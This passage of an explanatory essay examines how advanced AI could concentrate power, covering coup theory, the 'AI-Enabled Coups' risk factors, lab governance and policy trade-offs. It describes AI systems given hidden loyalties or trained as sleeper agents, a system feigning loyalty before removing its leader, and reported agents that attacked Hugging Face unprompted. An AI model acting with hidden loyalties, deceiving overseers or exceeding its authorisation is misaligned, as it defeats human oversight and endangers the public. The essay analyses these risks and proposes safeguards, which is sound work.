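Poor countries could also lose their main route out of poverty. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and methods made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once machines no longer need workers. Countries with energy or minerals would still have something to sell, but natural resources account for only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

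Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate support for people who lose work, and help spread AI's benefits, including to developing countries. He wants to make membership attractive and staying out a disadvantage, so that other governments have a reason to meet the coalition's standards on safety and civil liberties. But the coalition would leave out people whose rulers refuse, and they have the least power to change those rulers' minds. The proposal also doesn't commit members to sharing any fixed part of their revenue.

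A windfall commitment could pay people directly, wherever they live. If a company had promised 20% of its yearly profits above $1 trillion and earned $3 trillion, it would owe $400 billion, or about $49 for each person in the world. That would change little in a rich country, but it is 23 days' income for someone living on $2.15 a day. Nearly three-quarters of people in the Democratic Republic of Congo lived on less than that in 2024. The company's home government could still tax the profits first or block the payments, and the people who most needed the money would have no vote there.

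## How a small group could use AI to take power

A government that lives on income from AI may lose little by ignoring its citizens, but it still needs soldiers and officials to carry out its orders. So does anyone who wants to overthrow it. These people can refuse, which has long limited what rulers and plotters can do. In August 1991, hardliners trying to take over the Soviet Union had far more force than the politicians resisting them, but they called off an attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would disobey, as Orbach (2017) recounts in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

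### Why coups depend on what soldiers expect

Orbach was reviewing Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which people do best by making the same choice as everyone else. Most soldiers want to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so they join whichever side they think the others will join. Some earlier scholars had treated a coup as a battle, which the more capable side wins, and others as a kind of election, in which soldiers back the side they agree with. Officers in Ghana told Singh that their own political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose.

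Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0. The officer also prefers the government, so staying loyal is worth an extra 2 whoever wins. If p is the chance that the coup succeeds, the expected payoffs are

joining the coup: 10p

staying loyal: 10(1 − p) + 2

Joining is better once p is above 60%. An officer who dislikes the plotters may therefore help them if they seem likely to win. Both sides try to look like the winner. A public announcement works better for this than private messages because each officer knows the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of Singh's argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

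Between 1950 and 2000, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one coup attempt, according to Lawfare. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* explains that attempts have since become much rarer, and that an army that has already staged a successful coup is much more likely to try again. Most rich democracies therefore start with a low risk of a coup.

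Orbach accepts the coordination theory but thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians, partly because seven of the eight coups Singh studied closely were in Ghana. In Japan in 1936, rebel officers lost their remaining support when the emperor, whom soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels broadcast from a major television station, but the president reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that people may withhold the help a coup needs because they think it is wrong, as well as because they think it will lose.

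### Three ways to do without supporters

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes state power by relying on AI instead of the many human supporters that earlier plotters needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. The paper considers AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. It identifies three risk factors.

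The first is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, meaning that the systems follow those leaders' instructions even when a human employee might refuse. Leaders could want this without planning a coup, because obedient systems are useful in everyday work. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict.

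Automating even a small part of an army could change whether a coup succeeds. In a simple example, an army has ten units, one of them automated and under a plotter's control. Human commanders lead the other nine. The first will join after seeing one unit on the plotter's side, the second after seeing two, and so on up to nine. Once the automated unit moves, the first commander joins, then the second, until all ten units are on the plotter's side. If the most willing commander needed to see two units, nobody would join the automated one. Real armies are less tidy than this, and a government could have automated units of its own.

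The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, in which a system appears to serve an institution while advancing somebody else's interests. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are best placed to arrange this. Once AI does most of a company's research, a chief executive could have it build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of those might run military equipment. Researchers have already trained models as "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. When the paper came out in April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to detect, and it would have been very hard to add to a major system unnoticed.

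An AI system with a hidden loyalty does what the person it secretly serves wants, so progress on intent alignment wouldn't prevent such loyalties. That progress could even help plotters, who need to be sure that the system will obey them when they try to take power.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. For safety reasons, companies may withhold AI that is good at hacking or weapons research from the public and restrict most employees' access to it. A chief executive or head of state could still demand unrestricted use. They would then have expert help with strategy, propaganda and law that no opponent could match, and outsiders might not know how capable the system was.

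Each factor makes the others worse. For example, a chief executive with an openly obedient AI workforce could use it to create hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best research tools would make those loyalties harder for others to find.

### How automated research could widen a lead

Exclusive access matters most if one developer is far ahead. Suppose two developers each make one unit of progress a month, and the leader is three months ahead, so the gap is three units. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to take over the research, and the leader starts to progress ten times as fast. During the three months before its rival reaches the same point, the leader advances by 30 units. It is still three months ahead, but the gap in capability is now ten times as large, equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

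The gap would be smaller if each advance took more research than the last, or if experiments had to wait for computing power. It could also grow. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader could use its advantage to buy more chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for restrictions on them.

Developers are already trying to automate their research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, examined the document Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. On his reading, using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

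Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one AI company might be able to run one to ten billion copies of a system that works as well as a person, assuming that AI uses computing power as efficiently as the brain. That looks very high next to the figures Restrepo cites, by which all the world's computers today equal at most 100,000 brains. But the argument holds with far fewer copies, because even 100,000 expert workers who never sleep, never resign and answer to one person would give that person a large advantage over any opposition party or regulator.

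### Coups, captured institutions and private armies

In Robert Wiblin's interview with Davidson, *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), the dangers fall into three groups:

| Route to power | Who might try it | What would have to be true first |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | A head of state, a senior officer or an AI company's leader | AI systems have replaced many soldiers |
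| Dismantling of checks from within | An elected leader | Government work depends on AI, or the leader has far better AI than opponents |
| Privately built force | The head of a company far ahead of all others | AI can design and make weapons with hardly any workers |

In a military coup, a small group turns the state's own forces against it. Automated forces might obey the group because their command rules put one person's orders first, because they were secretly designed to serve it, or because someone has hacked them. AI could also help with a coup carried out by human soldiers. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could tell all of them at once that the others had already joined.

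An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on the presidency without needing robots. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, and selectively, against opponents. Replacing officials with obedient AI systems would also remove the people who now refuse improper orders or report them to the press. This would be especially worrying at electoral commissions, because their job is to check the government. This route requires the least new technology, and each step might be legal or at least arguable in court.

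A private army is the most remote of the three. Building one has always taken many workers and a long time, so governments would notice. In the *AI-Enabled Coups* scenario, a company has to automate research and then factories, and then expand too fast for the state to respond. The paper cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to under $1. But robots would also have to become much more capable, and factories take time to build.

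### Power that nobody has to seize

A group can gain too much power without a coup. In *The Sources of Social Power* (1986), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised force, and political power from running a state. Different groups have often held these kinds of power. In medieval Europe, for example, kings commanded armies while the Church shaped beliefs across kingdoms.

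A small group could use AI to gain political power without a coup or any other use of force, by first gaining economic and ideological power. If a few companies' systems did most of an economy's work, those companies could decide where to build, whom to supply and which governments to help. If most people also got their news and advice from those companies' assistants, the companies could influence an election through small choices about how the assistants answer. They could then get many of the laws they wanted.

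A state could also gradually lose military power without any rebellion. A government that depended on one company for its weapons software or cyber defence would find it hard to regulate that company. Rules against coups would not cover any of this, because every contract, purchase and product could be lawful. People who lose one kind of power still have the others, so the greatest danger is that the same few people come to hold all four.

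### How concentrated AI is now

In late 2026, the evidence on concentration is mixed. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading companies' systems, which makes it hard for any company to keep today's capabilities to itself. But the lead in the example above was about as long, and automated research multiplied the gap in capability.

The leading companies also have stronger systems than the ones they sell. In August 2026, OpenAI preliminarily judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its safety framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the framework didn't yet specify safeguards for that level. OpenAI disclosed its judgement before releasing the model, but the public was relying on the company to do so.

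Few organisations can afford to compete at this level. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at about $800 billion. Leasing gives the company's suppliers some influence, because they could in principle cut it off. A company that owned all its data centres would not face that check.

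### Who can overrule Anthropic's leaders

Anthropic's filing describes an unusual division of control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the different kinds of shares, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, gives the number of directors that each group elects:

| Group | What it controls | Main limit |
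|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven board seats | The company can contest one of the four |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the other three seats | Ends once fewer than three have been in their holding company for 90 days |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | They decide only if most of the founders can't agree |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | No votes on most matters | They can vote where the law requires it |

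The trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its mission of benefiting humanity. It has five seats for people with no financial stake in the company, and they choose their own successors. One seat was empty when the company filed. The four members were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz thinks the group is good for governance but wasn't chosen for expertise in AI safety.

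Control of Anthropic could depend on the contestable board seat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, explains that the board's nominating committee can object when the trust fills this seat or removes its holder without alleging misconduct. If the committee objects, employees vote. The trust has three other seats and the founders have three, so in a dispute the employees could determine whether the trust keeps its majority. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Stock exchange rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

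This gives employees real influence, as long as there are many of them and they think for themselves. If AI took over most of their work, a much smaller and more carefully chosen staff might cast those votes.

A vacancy can also weaken the trust's control of the board. In early October 2026, before the company listed its shares, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. The trust had therefore elected only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't tell exactly how somebody might change or dissolve the trust.

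No single founder can direct the 50.1% vote, because a majority of the founders must agree. If only three remained, two would be enough, assuming each has an equal say. Once the founders' special share is gone, the trust will have the most power. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard to replace the whole board quickly.

It is less clear who could stop a particular decision, such as the release of a dangerous model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit rule that the board decides on releases. Shareholder votes and board seats also don't determine who inside the company can use an unreleased model without restrictions. A board can dismiss a chief executive for abusing that access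 only if it learns of the abuse.

### What OpenAI's board learned in 2023

OpenAI's structure looks stronger on paper. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds. These terms come from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so officials outside the company are watching whether it keeps them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the directors also "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" in safety decisions.

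The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone designated in his place ordinarily decides whether to release a model. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be overseeing themselves. According to Not For Private Gain, there is no public evidence that the foundation has any staff whose job is to oversee the company. The agreements required the foundation to add a second director who sits only on its own board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

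On 17 November 2023, an earlier OpenAI board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but that authority was worth little unless staff kept working under its decision. In this case, employees protected the chief executive. In another dispute they might restrain one, but they could do neither if AI had replaced them.

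### Safeguards and who would enforce them

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards and admit that they are unsure which exact rules would work best. The main ones would stop different things:

| Safeguard | What it would stop | Who would have to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against illegitimate use | Leaders openly using AI to seize power or persecute opponents | Developers, legislatures and courts |
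| Audits for hidden loyalties | Compromised systems spreading into armies and ministries | Independent auditors with deep access |
| Access for several parties | One group having capabilities that nobody else can match or check | Company boards, regulators and legislatures |
| AI that obeys the law over its operator | Unlawful orders from a commander or executive | Developers, the agencies that buy the systems, and courts |
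| Several suppliers for governments | One company's compromised system controlling a whole army | Procurement officials and legislatures |

Rules against illegitimate use can go into laws, contracts, and the documents that set out how a model should behave. A company can quickly change its own document, such as the one that sets hard rules for OpenAI's models. Contracts between developers and governments are more durable, because neither side can change them alone. Training a model to refuse isn't enough to enforce any of these rules, because a single request may look harmless. Lobbying is legal, and finding security flaws is also the first step in fixing them. Developers would need to keep records of how everyone, including senior executives, uses their systems, and have several people review the records for suspicious patterns.

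AI that puts the law above its operator's orders would restore some of the protection that human refusal provides now. A robot soldier could refuse an order to arrest the legislature, as a reluctant officer might today. But somebody has to decide what the law is when a president and a court disagree, and lawyers, or AI doing legal work, could make an unlawful order look valid. The safeguard is weakest against an elected leader who has the votes to change the law. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a simpler rule for weapons, that fully autonomous ones should never fire on their own country's citizens.

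Audits have to begin early, inside the AI companies, because later systems could inherit a hidden loyalty long before an army buys one of those systems. Auditors would need to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies can help by splitting development among several teams and having more than one person review each change. They can also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, which would reveal later tampering. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to host embedded evaluators, who could look for hidden loyalties if they had enough access. An audit is much less reliable if only the company being audited has AI good enough to carry it out.

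Several parties can have access without everything being made public. Davidson and colleagues would make help with strategy widely available, give hacking tools first to the people defending important systems, and limit military research to several government bodies. Legislators from all major parties should at least know what the strongest systems can do. The case for sharing access is also an argument against putting all development into one national project, although such a project might reduce other risks.

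Buying automated military systems from several suppliers limits how much of an army one compromised system can control, and lets the systems monitor one another. This achieves little if all the suppliers use the same developer's AI to design their products. Governments would therefore have to check whose AI was used to design each product, and might have to pay more for a weaker system from a second source. Command should also be divided, so that no single person controls enough automated weapons to stage a coup.

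A leader trying to seize power could first try to remove all of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so making it difficult would deter some of them. They also think leaders have a reason to agree on safeguards now, because none of them can be sure who will be able to take over later.

### Rivals, institutions and disobedient AI

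One objection is that rivals may catch up before a leading company could do anything with its advantage. The short lead over open-weight models in 2026 supports this objection, and a close race would make a private army or a successful attack on a country's military systems much less likely. Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is far greater with only one leading project, but reply that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI speeds up its own development. An elected leader also doesn't need to be ahead of any AI company, only ahead of the opposition, the courts and the press, which have much less money to spend on AI.

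Institutions might also resist, as the crowds and political parties did in Turkey. Armies are cautious about new weapons, and officers have a strong interest in keeping their authority rather than handing it to machines controlled by one politician. This is a good reason to think an AI-enabled military coup is still some way off. But fear of a foreign rival could overcome this caution, and institutions resist through the people automation would replace. Institutional resistance will be most effective while institutions are deciding whether to buy such systems and on what terms.

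Finally, the AI might not stay loyal to the plotter. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own systems were responsible. A person who planned to seize a country with such systems would have to trust them completely, with no human supporters to keep them in check.

In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. Davidson and colleagues likewise think a system that only pretended to be loyal might help a coup succeed and then remove its leader. Plotters who noticed this risk would probably give up, but those who were overconfident about their control of the AI would go ahead.

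## Where reducing one risk raises another

Competing AI developers can check one another's systems for signs of a planned coup, but they also push one another to cut back on safety. Many policies, including merging AI projects, publishing models, licensing developers and taxing automation, reduce at least one of the three risks but can make another worse.

### One project or several

*The Manhattan Trap* recounts that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. Merging the American companies would end the race between them, and Gan's model supports the idea that fewer developers means less danger.

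The best argument for merging AI projects is that each separate project is another chance of catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. A single project with the same 5% chance would be much safer, and it could pause without a domestic rival overtaking it. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a forum post mostly about the dangers of centralised power, concedes that scattered development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. The advantage of merging shrinks if all five developers use similar methods and would make the same mistakes, or if foreign projects continue.

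The most detailed comparison is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper's best guess, which is very uncertain, is that merging the projects would do more harm than good. It predicts that merging would reduce racing between Western companies by less than it seems, because a government could regulate several companies instead of merging them. Rivals also sometimes compete to be safer, by examining one another's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible.

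Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead over China, giving the project more time to slow down when its systems became dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models. Officials who had created the project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a rival might attack the project. The rival might use only cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding a nuclear war. Secrecy would do little to protect data centres that satellites can see, and it would prevent public scrutiny at home.

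The risk of concentrated power is the main reason Forethought concludes against a single project. A single project would have no competitor with the skill to find hidden loyalties in its systems, and no commercial need to sell its best AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project more easily than five.

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which the US government responds to Chinese progress by putting all AI development under a nine-member council. The company with the early lead gains power without having to break a law or use force. It gets three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president wants to block its merger with another developer, the council's economic models predict that doing so would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory, and the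 president gives up.

Much of the disagreement about merging comes from different estimates of misalignment risk. Forethought's authors put the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, so even a perfect merger could lower total risk by less than 10 percentage points. Someone who accepts Gan's 75% for a three-way race has far more to gain from merging, and might reasonably accept a higher risk of dictatorship.

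### Open models and the people with the most chips

Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) makes it harder for one company to keep a capability to itself, because anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. But the developer can't take the weights back, and users can remove safeguards, such as those meant to stop the model from helping to make a biological weapon. Foreign rivals get the model too, which shortens the lead that might have given a careful developer time to pause.

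Equal access to weights also doesn't mean equal power. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), James Tillman of Forethought explains that some recent models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. An early example was the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which considered 1,600 simulated continuations per move in training but played better when it could run more. If two people played each other using the same Go program, the one with the bigger computer would usually win. A company with 100,000 chips could likewise get much better research or military planning out of an open model than a town council with ten. Open weights would then shift power from the companies that train models to those that own data centres, though some companies do both.

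Open weights could also push wages down faster. In the earlier example, a translator earns $30 an hour for work that AI can do for $2 of compute. A company with the only such AI might charge $25, so the translator could still earn up to $25. If anyone could run the model, competition would push the price towards $2, and the translator's wage would fall with it. Clients would save more money, but a government would have less profit to tax on the translator's behalf. Under a single national project, wages would fall more slowly, AI would cost more, and whoever controlled the project would make a large profit.

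Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a middle course between secrecy and open weights in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. The public would know what the latest systems can do and could criticise the people making decisions about them. Outside scientists could study the models and challenge the developer's case that they are safe, but terrorists wouldn't get the weights. This would make secret plots harder without arming anyone, though outsiders still couldn't use the strongest systems.

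### Licences and caps

In June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the US government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A binding rule like this could slow every developer at once. In July Kokotajlo and a colleague went further, proposing to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. They argue that the extra time would reduce the risks of loss of control, concentrated power and mass job loss together, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

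Another objection to such rules is that they protect incumbents. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares them to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process too expensive for generic manufacturers. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that put frontier companies at a disadvantage (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)).

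How much a cap on AI capability protects the leader depends on the type of cap. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 50. If a rule lets each grow by at most 20% a year, after five years they can reach about 249 and 124. The leader is then still twice as capable, and the gap between them has more than doubled. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 100 for everyone, the follower can catch up. A shared ceiling that rises as safety improves therefore protects the leader much less than a limit on growth rate does.

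A White House official said in March 2026 that the United States had at least five frontier developers and no problem with concentration "right now" (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). Licensing could reduce that number over time if some of them failed and nobody could afford to replace them. Licensing also gives power to whoever grants the licences. A president who wanted obedient AI companies could approve models from loyal developers quickly and delay everyone else's.

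### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Developers could avoid giving a government this power by agreeing on a pace themselves, but competition law makes that risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but when competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts condemn the agreement regardless of the reasons for it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop products.

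Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies because a catastrophe would harm people who never bought anything from them, but few company lawyers would want to test that in court.

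The more firmly developers commit to pausing, the greater their legal risk. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are riskier, because one company's failed test would restrict another's output. A formal pact is the riskiest, because the notifications, inspections and penalties that would help enforce it would also be evidence of an illegal agreement. The legally safest option is therefore for one company to slow down alone, but in Gan's model this brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

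The first lawsuit came on 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's call for pacing. Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Their lawyers used the companies' own public statements as evidence (Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a waiver from competition law. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company choosing to do so on its own (Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

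Few competition lawyers want to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and one said that industries have often used safety to justify standards that shut out competitors. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. But many of the Chamber's experts would welcome official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a particular plan. In February 2026 the department and the Federal Trade Commission asked the public whether to replace the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had withdrawn (Mercatus Center).

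Guidance would help, but it wouldn't stop customers or state governments from suing. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified levels of capability, because developers who obey a law aren't conspiring. That would settle the legal problem, but a political problem would remain because officials would decide how fast AI may advance.

### Taxing automation in one country

A country could protect wages by making automation more expensive. Suppose an insurer pays $10 for a person to process a claim and $2 for AI to do it. A tax of $9 on each automated claim raises the cost of AI to $11, so the person keeps the job and the tax raises no money. With a tax of $5, AI costs $7 and replaces the person, but the government collects $5 per claim that it can spend on support. The government must choose between keeping the job and raising the money, and the more it relies on the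 money, the more it resembles a rentier state.

Trade makes both versions harder. If the tax applies only to claims processed inside the country, the insurer can send them to a foreign data centre and pay $2. The government could instead tax every automated service sold to its residents, wherever the work is done. That would protect jobs serving the home market, but customs officers can't easily tell whether a person or an AI processed a claim abroad. The tax also wouldn't help exporters, who would be selling a $10 service against foreign competitors charging little more than $2. Jobs that must be done near the customer, such as home care, would be much easier to protect.

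These cross-border effects may explain why a government that wanted to protect workers would still hesitate. A small country that acted alone could lose its exporters and the taxes they pay, and end up depending on foreign AI companies anyway. A large country that acted alone would reduce AI companies' sales, and therefore the reward for winning the race, but it might also fear giving a rival the lead. Korinek and Suh found that slower automation can prevent a collapse in wages, but their model has no foreign competitors.

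US officials have reportedly discussed taking government stakes in AI companies (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Dividends from those stakes could support people who lose their jobs, but the government would also earn more when the companies grew, so it would have less reason to slow them down.

### The trade-offs side by side

Each effect in this table has its kind of support in brackets:

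| Policy | Racing | Incomes | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Falls at home (model), may rise between states (argument) | Wages fall more slowly, AI costs more (argument) | Rises (argument) |
| Open weights | Falls if all developers share all their findings at once (model), but foreign rivals catch up (argument) | Cheaper services, lower wages, less profit to tax (argument) | Falls while open models stay close to the best (evidence), but owners of compute gain (argument) |
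| Licences or caps | Falls if they bind everyone (model) | More time to adjust, which can prevent a wage collapse (model) | Leading companies and the licensing authority gain (argument) |
| Automation tax in one country | Falls at home, may rise abroad (argument) | Wages hold up without foreign competition (model), but production may leave (argument) | Workers keep some leverage (argument), but a state living on AI revenue may become less accountable (evidence from oil) |

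A comparison based only on the models would favour a single project, because they leave out its main cost, concentrated power.

### Sharing control and access

Some designs try to get the benefits of central control without creating a monopoly. In one of Forethought's suggestions, a central project would do only two things: run the expensive first stage of training and test the resulting models for safety. It would have to give models nearly as good as its best to several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would end the most dangerous part of the race and still let customers choose between suppliers. But the project would share its models only because a rule required it to, not because it needed customers as a company does, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the rule.

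It also suggests keeping several developers but requiring them to get approval from a common body before training a much more capable system. The leader could also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best one. Rivals would then be at most about a year behind if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or a month behind if automated research made it grow tenfold in a month. The limit on the lead would therefore be tightest when progress was fastest, which is when a lead would be most dangerous. Selling the weights would also spread powerful models sooner, so the buyers would need very good security.

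Several countries could share control of one project instead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* starts from the possibility that the first developer of AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. That possibility strengthens the case for having a coalition of democracies run the project, under a temporary agreement with fixed voting shares. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Forethought has also discussed Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for treating AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon. But Intelsat never had the power to overwhelm the countries outside it. Once the AGI project had succeeded, China would have little reason to trust the coalition's assurances unless China had its own inspectors inside the project or some other way to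 enforce them.

Unless the risk of misalignment is very high, keeping several developers under common rules looks safer than having a single project, because a bad rule is easier to reverse than a monopoly. Much would depend on how the approval body made decisions. If stopping a training run required every member's agreement, one ally of the developer could block it. Letting any member order a short pause, and requiring a majority vote to restart, would make stopping easier, but a rival could abuse that power to delay a competitor.

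## How talk of a race can speed up the race

Common rules for AI developers work only if each government expects the others to follow them, and public speech can weaken that expectation. A race narrative is the public claim that countries or companies are in a contest for AI that only one can win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and argues that such talk could push China into a race it has not yet joined.

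### How a speech changes the decision

In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state gets a payoff of 4 if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 75% chance that its rival will hold back. It expects 3 from holding back (0.75 × 4) and 2.75 from racing (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2), so it holds back. Then the rival's president gives a speech promising total victory in AI, and the government lowers its estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races, although nobody has built anything new.

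A speech can also change the payoffs, by making victory sound more valuable or by making restraint look weak to voters. The amounts in the last two rows here are only examples:

| What the speech changes | Chance of rival restraint needed | Government's estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 75% | Hold back |
| The rival seems more likely to race | 67% | 60% | Race |
| Racing alone seems worth 3.5 instead of 3 | 80% | 75% | Race |
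| Holding back costs the leader 0.5 in support at home | 83% | 75% | Race |

If leaders come to value winning alone at more than 4, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint is not worthwhile even if they are sure the rival will hold back.

Most speeches would change nothing in this example. A fall from 95% to 80% leaves the government above the threshold, and a government that started at 50% was already racing. But near the threshold, a small drop can push one government into racing, which gives its rival good reason to lower its own estimate. If the rival races too, the president who gave the speech can cite that as proof of having been right.

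There are real examples of this in American politics. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the prize for winning seem larger by writing that the survival of the free world was at stake. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI's advice to the US government described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anyone who believes that will think China is unlikely to hold back.

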